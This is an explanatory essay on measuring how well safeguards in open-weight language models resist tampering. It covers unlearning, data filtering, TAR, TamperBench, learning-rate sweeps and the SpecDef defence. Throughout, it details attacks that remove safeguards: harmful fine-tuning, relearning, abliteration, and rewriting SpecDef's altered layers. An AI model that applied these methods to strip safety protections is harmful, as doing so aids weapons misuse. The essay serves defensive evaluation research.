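# Tamper resistance as a property of reachable models, not of training runs

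## Open-weight models and what tampering with them means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers often add safeguards before they publish such a model, so that it refuses to help build a biological weapon, for example, or lacks the knowledge to help. Tampering is any change to the model's weights or internal activations that removes a safeguard or restores a suppressed capability. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard withstands such changes, and researchers disagree on how to measure it.

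The question has become more pressing as open-weight models have improved. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimated that the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, a toolkit for testing safeguards, put the gap at several months and noted that developers of closed models had begun to warn of dangerous capabilities in their own systems. (The word "tampering" has a second sense in policy writing. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues reserves it for secret interference while a system is under development, such as planting hidden code.)

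### Weights, loss and training

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The weights are the learned numbers in that calculation, and even a small modern model has several billion of them. Activations are the intermediate values the calculation produces for a particular input. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as one that includes all the weights, the tool that cuts text into tokens, a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. The training data and training code can stay private, so "open-weight" does not mean the same as "open source".

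Training starts from a measure of error called the loss. In ordinary language training the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent is the method that lowers it: a program works out, for every weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a little that way. One such move is a step, and the learning rate sets how far the weights move. In symbols, with *w* for the list of all weights, *L* for the loss and *η* for the learning rate, a step replaces

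*w* with *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*),

where ∇*L*(*w*), the gradient, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The programs that carry this out, called optimizers, refine the rule in various ways, and each step normally uses a small batch of examples instead of the whole dataset.

Pretraining, the first stage, runs over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of general text and uses most of the compute. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, starting from weights that already work. A training recipe is one fixed choice of optimizer, learning rate, data and number of steps. A developer can use fine-tuning to add a refusal, a law firm to improve legal drafting, and an attacker to remove the refusal, all with the same arithmetic.

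### Control after publication

A company that keeps its model closed also controls the training. Customers send text and receive text, and filters can check both. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but they run it on their own machines, so they can inspect the customer's data, mix in safety examples or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues sort defences by when they act, and point out that those applied during or after fine-tuning depend on this central control. Once the weights are public, whoever downloads them picks the optimizer, the learning rate, the data and the number of steps. The developer supplies only the starting point, called the defended model, which is the published model with an added safeguard meant to survive tampering.

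Developers also cannot recall the weights that tampering starts from. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can release a corrected version, but as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, it helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. Filters shipped with an open-weight model also offer little protection, since users can switch them off.

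A user can weaken a model's safeguards without training it. Casper and colleagues list changes that can do this, including deleting some of the weights, merging the model with another, storing the weights at lower precision, and altering the activations while the model runs. Most research on resistance has tested only fine-tuning. Tampering also does not require bad intent, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals as a side effect.

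Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them harder. This seems unavoidable, because an attacker with unlimited resources could ignore the published weights and train a new model from scratch. Resistance is therefore a matter of how much effort an attack takes, and any claim about it has to state that amount in some unit.

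### Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering

Developers of open-weight models rely mainly on three kinds of safeguard, which leave the weights in quite different states.

In **refusal training**, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples in which harmful requests are refused. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested which weights produce the refusals by copying selected weights from a safety-trained model into one with the same architecture but without safety training. In one pair of seven-billion-parameter models, copying only the feed-forward weights, which process each position in the text separately, led the model without safety training to refuse 19, 17 and 27 out of 30 harmful prompts on three test sets. Copying only the attention weights, which pass information between positions, produced 5, 2 and 10 refusals. A second pair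 showed the same ordering, though on one test set the feed-forward weights produced only 4 refusals out of 30. The team had picked prompts on which the two original models disagreed, so the figures measure how much of that difference was transferred and are weak evidence of how safe the hybrid would be in use.

The untrained model in each pair had already been answering those prompts. Refusal training affects whether a model uses a capability, but the capability stays in the weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) supports the same reading with evidence about how refusal is lost. In its experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data did not erase the internal signal for refusal, which still rose through the later layers of the network, but a competing signal for compliance rose earlier and reached a higher level.

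**Unlearning** aims at the knowledge. The developer takes a finished model and trains it on a loss with two parts, as in the method that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced:

*L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub> + *α* *L*<sub>retain</sub>.

The forget loss is small when the model's activations on hazardous text have moved in a chosen direction, away from expertise. Li and colleagues computed this direction by taking the activations for a prompt that casts the model as a novice in some subject and subtracting the activations for a prompt that casts it as an expert. The retain loss is small when the activations on ordinary text stay where they were. The number *α* sets the balance between the two losses. The method adjusts weights in only three neighbouring layers.

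Because so much of the network is unchanged, the knowledge may still be there and only be harder to access. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for procedures whose result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data, and would call much current work suppression, editing or obfuscation. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes removing the influence of data on the parameters from suppressing information in the outputs. Researchers on tamper resistance mostly use "unlearning" more loosely. They call the corresponding failure relearning, which is further training that brings back knowledge or behaviour the developer tried to remove.

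**Filtering** removes documents on a hazardous subject from the pretraining data so that the model never learns their contents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched for documents with at least two terms from a list of suspect words, and in one version used a small classifier to check the matches. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge, but only has to elicit it from a model that was trained to refuse.

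A developer cannot apply data filtering to an existing model without retraining it. The filtered models could also still use information in their prompts, and answered hazardous questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Casper and colleagues judge from the studies so far that filtering works for whole domains of science or engineering, but does not produce durable safeguards against simpler tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests.

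### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers cannot safely publish an exam on weapons-making, so they usually test safeguards with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li and colleagues released in 2024. More recent papers use a smaller version; *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, gives 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000 and removed whatever they considered sensitive. The remaining questions test knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it. One representative biology question is about which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which gene therapists also need to know.

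Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues add that the biology questions test facts but not other skills that real assistance may require, such as interpreting images or using tools.

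Mid-range scores are harder to interpret than the 25% baseline suggests. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so a model that scores 40% may have almost no knowledge of the subject. They built two stricter versions. One discards the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. In the other, which has 1,076 questions, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the options never appear side by side.

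A low score is also weaker evidence of missing knowledge in a defended model than in an ordinary one, because the safeguard may have blocked the answer and left the knowledge in place. To look for such hidden knowledge, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of their unlearned models, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But this check did not cover altered weights. A WMDP score likewise applies only to the weights that were tested, so researchers have to score the model again after someone tampers with it.

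WMDP does not measure refusal, so Hossain and colleagues measure it with StrongREJECT, which rates replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they are. To ensure that the model remains useful, they count only attacks that lower its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, their search found models that scored as very harmful but were too damaged to give anyone practical help.

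### The attacker's budget

If tamper resistance can be overcome with enough resources, the attacker's budget is the resources they have for doing so. It has three parts, all counted from the defended weights onward. The budget excludes the cost of pretraining, which is hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, because the attacker can download the pretrained weights for free.

*Compute* is work done by machines, which can be billed by the hour. Tampering with a model can require little of it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early case in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for under $200. The heaviest attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models lasted about 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two high-end processors.

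*Data* means training examples. Those same 10,000 steps used 305 million tokens, which amounted to two passes through a collection of more than 24,000 documents that someone else had already gathered. If no such collection existed for a subject, an attacker would have to find texts and recognise which were relevant, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

*Information* covers every bit that the attacker brings from outside the defended weights, including the code of the procedure. A small amount can save a lot of work, as the combination to a safe does. Training examples are information too, so this part of the budget overlaps with data, but the amounts of each can differ greatly. A million near-identical examples add little information, and one short instruction about which weights to alter might replace them all. A more basic reason to limit information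 is that an attacker could otherwise overwrite the published weights with those of another, unprotected model, and every safeguard would count as broken with almost no compute or training data used.

Reports of tamper resistance seldom use these units. They typically give the number of fine-tuning steps that a safeguard survived. Casper and colleagues observe that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The count also applies only to the training recipe that the tester chose. An attacker may use another learning rate, other data, or a procedure with no steps, and will judge the attack by the model it produces. The alternative is to treat resistance as a property of the reachable set, meaning all the models that some procedure could produce from the defended weights within a given budget, rather than of one training run.

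## Resistance measured by a fixed list of training attacks

Researchers usually test a safeguard by attacking it themselves. They draw up a list of training recipes, run each one on the defended model and score the resulting models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) turned this practice into a definition. It calls a safeguard tamper-resistant if a chosen safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks, but the tester decides what counts as broad and strong.

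### Why researchers use a list

A fixed list of attacks produces results that others can check, and it allows comparison between defences whose designers each chose their own tests. RepNoise, for example, introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024), trains a model towards three goals at once. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as weakening the model's predictions on harmful text, preserving its ability on harmless tasks, and pushing its activations on harmful text towards random noise. In the original experiments, training the defence for more passes through the data produced a model that was easy to attack. Tamirisa and colleagues later ran five fine-tuning attacks on the released RepNoise model, and the share of harmful test prompts that succeeded rose from 18.8% to 74.5%. Under the same attacks, a model with ordinary refusal training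 ended at 72.5%. The comparison is rough, because one model was built on Llama 2 and the other on Llama 3, but it gives no sign of added resistance.

A list of common recipes also resembles what most people who tamper with models would do. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that users had explicitly tuned to lack safeguards. Someone who wants such a model can copy a published recipe and has little reason to invent a new one. People who damage a safeguard by accident, while fine-tuning on harmless data, are not searching for the worst case, so a test with ordinary settings is close to the right measure for them.

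Any shared list of attacks would also improve on current practice. Public disclosures give no sign that leading open-weight developers thoroughly test their models after removing the safeguards, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a paper that offers software for such tests.

The argument from typical attackers may not hold for long. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that AI agents can increasingly do the engineering work of fine-tuning, so an attacker needs less expertise. An attacker with a capable agent could have it try dozens of settings instead of copying one.

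### TAR: training a model against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues used a list of attacks to build a defence as well as to test it. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with a simple safeguard that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random directions. This safeguard offers little protection against tampering by itself. In their tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, it cut the model's score on the WMDP biology questions to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought the score back up to 61.6% on average.

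The second stage consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, a program simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the current model for 64 steps. For biology there were six simulated attackers, which combined three choices of training text with two learning rates. In the outer loop, the program measures how much the attack achieved and adjusts the original, pre-attack weights so that the next attack will achieve less. The team ran 750 outer steps. With *w* for the weights, the aim is to minimise

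*λ*<sub>TR</sub> · average over attacks of *L*<sub>TR</sub>(attack(*w*)) + *λ*<sub>retain</sub> · *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*w*).

The first term is the tamper-resistance loss, computed on the model after the attack. The second keeps the published model useful by penalising errors and changes in activations on ordinary text. The two *λ* values set the balance between these terms. Calculating exactly how a change in *w* affects the attacked model would mean tracing it through every attack step, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead approximates the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

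For hazardous text, Tamirisa and colleagues based *L*<sub>TR</sub> on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is highest when the model treats every token as equally likely, and so predicts nothing. Training for high entropy eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. They had found that a more obvious choice, the negative of the attacker's own loss, failed even though it rewards the defender whenever the attacker's predictions get worse. The model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps, after which it fell quickly. For refusal, they used a loss that is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

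The team then tested the biology version with 26 attacks and the chemistry and cybersecurity versions with 24 each. The attacks lasted 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated ones, and differed in optimizer, learning rate, batch size and data. Some trained all the weights, while others trained only a small set of added weights. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25, and on the parts of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, that are unrelated to the hazardous subject.

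| Subject | WMDP, undefended | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack (average) | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, TAR before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The four other defences in the biology comparison ended between 61.3% and 66.0% under the same attacks, so the list was strong enough to break them. TAR did much better, but lost about 10 points of general knowledge. Its results for refusal were weaker. Harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time after the attacks, against 72.5% for the undefended model, and before any attack, the TAR model was less safe than the undefended one (31.4% against 14.7%).

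The averages in the table are a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker keeps only the best result. Two of the 26 biology attacks used only harmless text, which would tend to lower the average. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance varied when the attacker trained only a small set of added weights, or used some learning rates outside the range of the simulated attacks.

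Where TAR did keep the hazardous score low, the attacked model's general ability was also low. This counts in the defence's favour, but it could hurt honest users whose data happen to include some hazardous text. Fine-tuning on clean data still worked. Training on economics texts raised the biology-defended model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

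*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that TAR's resistance over 1,000 steps depended on the order in which the attacker's training examples were shuffled. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to a software library that had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks had used data orders that the defence had already met in training. After they fixed this, TAR held for 500 steps in nearly all of their attacks, but results at 1,000 steps varied from run to run. Shuffling order, which few people would consider part of an attack, was enough to change the conclusion about how long the safeguard lasts. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that hazardous text in their supposedly harmless training data had left the model vulnerable to certain prompts, and they retrained it on cleaned data. The scores in the table come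 from the corrected version.

### TamperBench: a common list with a search

The benchmark that Hossain and colleagues published in February 2026 fixes the kinds of attack and searches over their settings. Eight of its nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful or harmless data, and the ninth alters activations while the model runs. For each model and attack, the software tries 40 combinations of settings and reports the most harmful result that stays within the limit on lost usefulness. This is much closer to an attacker's point of view than an average over fixed settings.

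The designers explain their motive by citing a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred. In a 2025 talk, Casper put the confirmed figure lower, at a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred. Part of the confusion comes from differences in testing. Hossain and colleagues compared four well-known defences, including TAR, and found that the four original evaluations had no harmfulness measure in common.

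They ran the benchmark on 21 models, five of which had added defences. For every model, at least one attack raised the score on StrongREJECT, a 0-to-1 scale of harmful compliance, above 0.74 while leaving most of the model's usefulness intact. Ordinary models of seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the same Llama model undefended. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on the MMLU-Pro reasoning test before any attack, against roughly 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. When the team applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced average harmfulness slightly on one (from 0.85 to 0.79) and had no effect on the others.

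These experiments cover refusal only. They do not contradict TAR's better results on hazardous knowledge, which need a separate test.

### The learning-rate sweep

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues ran such a test in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), as the baseline for their new defence, SpecDef, which slows training down. Domenic Rosati, the first author, had also led the work on RepNoise. The attacker fine-tuned each model on 1,020 biology questions from WMDP, six at a time, and the testers scored the model on 255 other questions. Each run ended when the score passed 60%, when the model's error on ordinary text showed that it was breaking down, or after 510 steps. The team repeated this at five learning rates, with three random seeds for each, on defended models that other groups had already released.

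The table shows the average number of steps needed to pass 60%. It gives the final score where the runs reached 510 steps without passing.

| Model | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU (the unlearning method of Li and colleagues) | not passed (55.8%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not passed (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
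| TAR | not passed (30.7%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

A tester who tried only the lowest rate would conclude that TAR works very well, because its score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% over 510 steps. At a rate ten times higher, TAR passed 60% after about 66 steps, which used roughly 400 exam questions. The sweep included nine defences that developers had added to finished models. Seven of them lasted all 510 steps at the lowest rate, but none of the nine lasted more than 90 steps on average at 8 × 10⁻⁶ and above.

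TAR still slowed the attack. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the attack took a little over three times as many steps as the 20 needed for the undefended model, partly because the undefended model started at 48.2%. The benefit nearly vanished against attacks on refusal. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned TAR's refusal version on harmful questions and answers until more than 60% of its replies were harmful. At the lowest rate, it stayed just under that level for about 2,600 steps. At 5 × 10⁻⁶ it passed 60% after 103 steps, compared with 96 for an undefended Llama model, and at 8 × 10⁻⁶ both took 76.

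The learning rate alone cannot explain TAR's failure on biology. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the defence mostly held for 500 steps at rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, yet in the later sweep it failed quickly at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The two experiments also used different data (biology texts in one, exam questions in the other) and different batch sizes, and neither team isolated the cause. Training on exam questions may teach a model the quirks of the exam as well as biology, though the known bias towards longer answers cannot by itself explain scores above 60%. TAR withstands 500 steps of training with some recipes but not with others that use no more compute.

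### Attacks outside the list

Fine-tuning is also only one way to tamper with a model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests TAR and SEAM against two well-known attacks that take little compute and involve no fine-tuning. SEAM is a defence designed so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general ability. Neither defence had been trained against such attacks.

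On the BeaverTails set of harmful prompts, the more effective attack raised the success rate from 2% to 73% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM. The rate rose from 5% to 26% for the same model with TAR, and from 13% to 85% with only ordinary refusal training. TAR gave real protection on this set, but on another, AdvBench, the success rate against it rose from 4% to more than 60%. For TAR on a third set, HarmBench, the paper gives conflicting figures of 33% and 77%. A prompt counted as successful if any of 96 variants of the attack worked on it. This scoring favors the attacker, although 20 variants picked at random achieved about 60% of the full effect on average. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own copy of TAR with shorter simulated attacks than the original, which may have weakened it.

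Even a list meant to represent typical attackers would have to include abliteration, the more effective of these two attacks, because many of the uncensored models that Casper counted on Hugging Face are labelled "abliterated".

### Whether a longer list would be enough

Defenders can accept all of this and reply that the lists were too short. Tamirisa and colleagues have evidence for this. An early version of TAR failed against a two-stage attack missing from its training list, which brought the WMDP biology score to 58.7%. After they added a 64-step version of the attack to the list, the 500-step version reached only 29.7%, and the average score over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Longer simulated attacks also made the defence last longer. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that developers could patch the remaining weaknesses in the same way. On this view, a wide enough list would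 approximate the worst case.

Let *H*(*a*) be the harmfulness of the model that attack *a* produces, or zero if the model is no longer usable. The tester knows the largest *H* among the attacks on the list, but the defender needs to know the largest *H* among all attacks within the attacker's budget. The first number can never exceed the second, and the two are close only if some attack on the list does nearly as well as the best attack within that budget.

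This is a realistic aim for numerical settings such as the learning rate. The sweep shows that results can change completely between 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, but a tester can try many values in between, roughly as TamperBench's search does. Kinds of attack are harder to cover because they do not lie along a scale that a tester can work through. The two-stage attack used the same optimizer and learning rates as others on the list and differed only in which data the model was trained on and when, yet it undid most of the defence. The attacks that Kuo and colleagues used have no learning rate to search over. Nobody has shown that there are only a few kinds of attack, or that a defence that withstands the known ones will withstand new ones.

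The test list would also have to be independent of the defence. If developers tune a safeguard against the same attacks used to test it, the score measures how well they fitted the list. Hossain and colleagues did this deliberately with a defence called Booster. They tuned it against a weak attack, limited to 64 steps and with 2% harmful data, and on one Qwen model harmfulness after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still 0.82 or higher for every version they tested. A developer could hold some attacks back for the final test, as Tamirisa and colleagues did in part, but the test would still cover only attacks that somebody had already thought of. The developer also has to settle the list before publishing the weights, and attackers can devise new attacks afterwards.

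## Resistance as slow convergence

Several groups have looked to the mathematics of optimization, which relates the number of training steps to the shape of the loss, to explain why a safeguard survives as many steps as it does. On this view, a defence works by making harmful training converge slowly, meaning that it takes longer to settle at a low loss. If the theory held, a developer could calculate the delay in advance and would depend less on which training recipes a tester happened to try.

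### A worked example

Take a loss *f* that depends on only two weights, *x* and *y*:

*f*(*x*, *y*) = ½(*x*² + 0.0001*y*²).

The loss is lowest where both weights are zero. Its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as a weight moves, is 1 in the *x* direction and 0.0001 in the *y* direction, so the surface is a long valley with steep sides and an almost level floor.

Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 removes the error in *x* in a single step. In the *y* direction each step leaves 99.99% of the error in place, so cutting it a hundredfold takes about 46,000 steps. A higher learning rate could at best halve that number, because training diverges in *x* above a rate of 2. Newton's method, which divides the slope in each direction by the curvature there, reaches the same minimum from the same starting point in one step. The 46,000 steps result from using gradient descent on this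 surface, and someone can avoid them by changing the method.

The condition number, *κ*, is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which here is 10,000. For bowl-shaped losses like this one, a standard result is that each step of gradient descent multiplies the squared distance to the minimum by at most 1 − 1/*κ*. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to build a defence that raises *κ* for harmful tasks.

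The guarantee is only an upper limit on the remaining error. In the example, it ensures that the error falls a hundredfold within about 92,000 steps, but gradient descent needs only half that many. If *y* starts at zero, one step is enough, even though the condition number is still 10,000. A high condition number therefore makes slow training possible but does not ensure it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le et al., 2026) raises this objection to defences of this kind.

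### Bounds on the number of steps

Rosati and colleagues, whose learning-rate sweep broke the earlier defences, base their theory on the smoothness constant, *L* (which no longer stands for the loss). It is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change as the weights move, and it is at least as large as the greatest curvature of the loss. In the example, *L* is 1.

Let *D* be the distance from the starting weights to a point where the gradient is zero. For gradient descent on a smooth loss, the number of steps that brings the size of the gradient down to *ε* is

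*k* = *L*²*D*²/*ε*².

Nesterov's method, which carries momentum over from earlier steps, does better when the loss is also convex, meaning bowl-shaped. It brings the loss to within *ε* of its minimum in

*k* = √(2*LD*²/*ε*) − 1

steps, and no method that uses only gradients has a better guarantee for this class of losses. Making *L* ten times larger multiplies the first number by 100 and the second by about 3.

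Rosati and colleagues present these as the numbers of steps needed, but their proofs show only that this many steps are enough, not that fewer would fail. The loss of a language model is also not convex. The bounds give good reason to expect that a larger *L* will slow training, but they cannot guarantee a minimum delay for any particular attack.

The formulas leave a defender few options. The team rejects trapping the attacker at a bad local minimum, because such points are rare in large networks and noisy training can escape them. It also rejects increasing *D*, since fine-tuning normally starts close to its target. The remaining option is to increase *L*, which also limits the learning rate because gradient descent diverges at rates above 2/*L*. The team found that many language models learn nothing at rates below about 10⁻⁶, because the updates are too small to have any effect. If *L*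 is so large that every rate above this floor causes divergence, the attacker has no working rate left.

### How SpecDef raises the curvature

The singular values of a weight matrix are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the greatest curvature of the loss. The bound is a product, and one of its factors is the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix. The other factors depend on neighbouring parts of the network and on how well their directions align with those of the matrix. Poor alignment weakens the bound, so the team excludes some types of matrix, including the query and key matrices, which determine how attention layers weight different positions.

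SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, multiplies the largest singular values in selected layers by a number *α*. Next to each of these layers, it inserts another that shrinks the same directions by the same factor, so the model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding errors.

A model with a single weight shows why this affects training. Suppose it multiplies its input by 1, and a developer replaces that weight with two, so that the model multiplies by 0.001 and then by 1,000. The output is unchanged. But adding 0.001 to the first weight now doubles the output, whereas adding 0.001 to the original weight would have changed it by 0.1%. With an input of 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the curvature for that weight rises from 1 to 1,000,000, so its highest stable learning rate falls by the same factor.

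In the main experiments, SpecDef modified the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. A developer does this once, before release, and for ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it took less than 15 seconds. Even with *α* at one billion, scores on four general benchmarks moved by no more than one point. SpecDef therefore takes far less computation than TAR and, for people who use the model as published, sacrifices far less ability. People who want to fine-tune the model fare much worse, because SpecDef obstructs training on any data, harmful or not.

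### Results on Llama and gpt-oss

Rosati and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, relearning and harmful fine-tuning. For relearning, they used a version of the model in which an unlearning method called ELM had suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology, and trained it on WMDP questions. For harmful fine-tuning, they trained the model on harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails. They repeated the harmful fine-tuning attack on gpt-oss-20b, training only a small set of added weights.

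As in the earlier sweep, a run ended when the attack passed 60% on its measure or the model broke down. The team defined breakdown, which they called divergence, as a doubling of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. They counted it as a success for the defence. The table shows the outcomes of three runs at each setting, with the average number of steps where the attack succeeded on the model without SpecDef.

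| Attack | Learning rate | No SpecDef | *α* = 1,000 | *α* = 10,000 | *α* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning, Llama | 10⁻⁶ | 120 steps | some diverged | all diverged | all diverged |
| Relearning, Llama | 10⁻⁵ | 26 steps | all diverged | all diverged | all diverged |
| Harmful fine-tuning, Llama | 10⁻⁶ | 293 steps | some diverged | some diverged | all diverged |
| Harmful fine-tuning, Llama | 10⁻⁵ | 63 steps | some diverged | some diverged | all diverged |
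| Harmful fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b | 10⁻⁴ | 580 steps | some diverged | all diverged | no result given |
| Harmful fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b | 10⁻³ | 193 steps | all diverged | all diverged | no result given |

With a large enough multiplier, SpecDef stopped every run at every rate in the sweep, which no earlier defence had done. Most of these runs had already diverged by the first check, after 10 steps. In the relearning test with *α* at 10,000, the damaged models ended with biology scores of 19% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing.

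Moderate multipliers could speed up an attack. In harmful fine-tuning of Llama at the lowest rate, with *α* at 10,000, at least one of the three runs passed 60% within about 20 steps, before its perplexity had doubled. The same attack took 293 steps without SpecDef. On gpt-oss-20b, a multiplier of 1,000 had a similar effect at the lowest rate. The harmfulness classifier sometimes flags garbled text, so part of this may reflect damage to the model, but the team also expected some acceleration. Raising the curvature makes the gradients larger, which can speed up training when the steps do not diverge. The right setting differed between two attacks on the same Llama architecture, and a developer who sets the multiplier too low may help the attacker.

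Each run stopped once perplexity had doubled, so the experiments do not show whether longer training would have repaired the model. The sweep on Llama also left out learning rates below 10⁻⁶, at which runs had never reached the target within the 510 steps allowed, but an attacker could train for much longer.

### Why Newton's method does not rescue the attacker

In the two-weight example, Newton's method removed the delay completely, so other optimizers that account for curvature might also defeat SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues tested Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon, three such optimizers that are practical for large models. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight, while Muon rebalances each update so that no direction dominates it.

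In the relearning test, every Sophia run diverged at a multiplier of 1,000, at all three learning rates. AdaHessian failed completely at 10,000. Muon did best. At its highest learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 shortened the attack from 316 steps to 140. At 10,000, a few runs at its lowest learning rate still did not diverge, but at 100,000 all runs diverged.

This is because the two-weight example has the same curvature everywhere. Newton's method uses the curvature at its current position, which is a good guide to the rest of the surface only if the curvature changes slowly. The method's speed depends on a second constant, a bound on how fast the curvature can change, and SpecDef often raises that constant too.

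The team checked this on a small network trained to classify points from two intertwined spirals. Using KFAC, which approximates the curvature in blocks, and the best settings they could find, the network classified 83.5% of points correctly before SpecDef and 61.6% after it. With Adam, the standard optimizer in their language-model tests, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 64.8%, and the best learning rate dropped from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷. The result for Newton's method itself is uninformative because accuracy was only about 62% both before and after SpecDef.

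These results rule out the simple objection that a better optimizer would break SpecDef. They do not address an attacker who changes the weights before training starts.

### What an informed attacker pays

SpecDef rewrites the weights without changing the function they compute, so an attacker can try to rewrite them again. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef is not secure against someone who recognises the layers it added. A developer might hide the changes better, but two theorems suggest that no defence of this type could hold.

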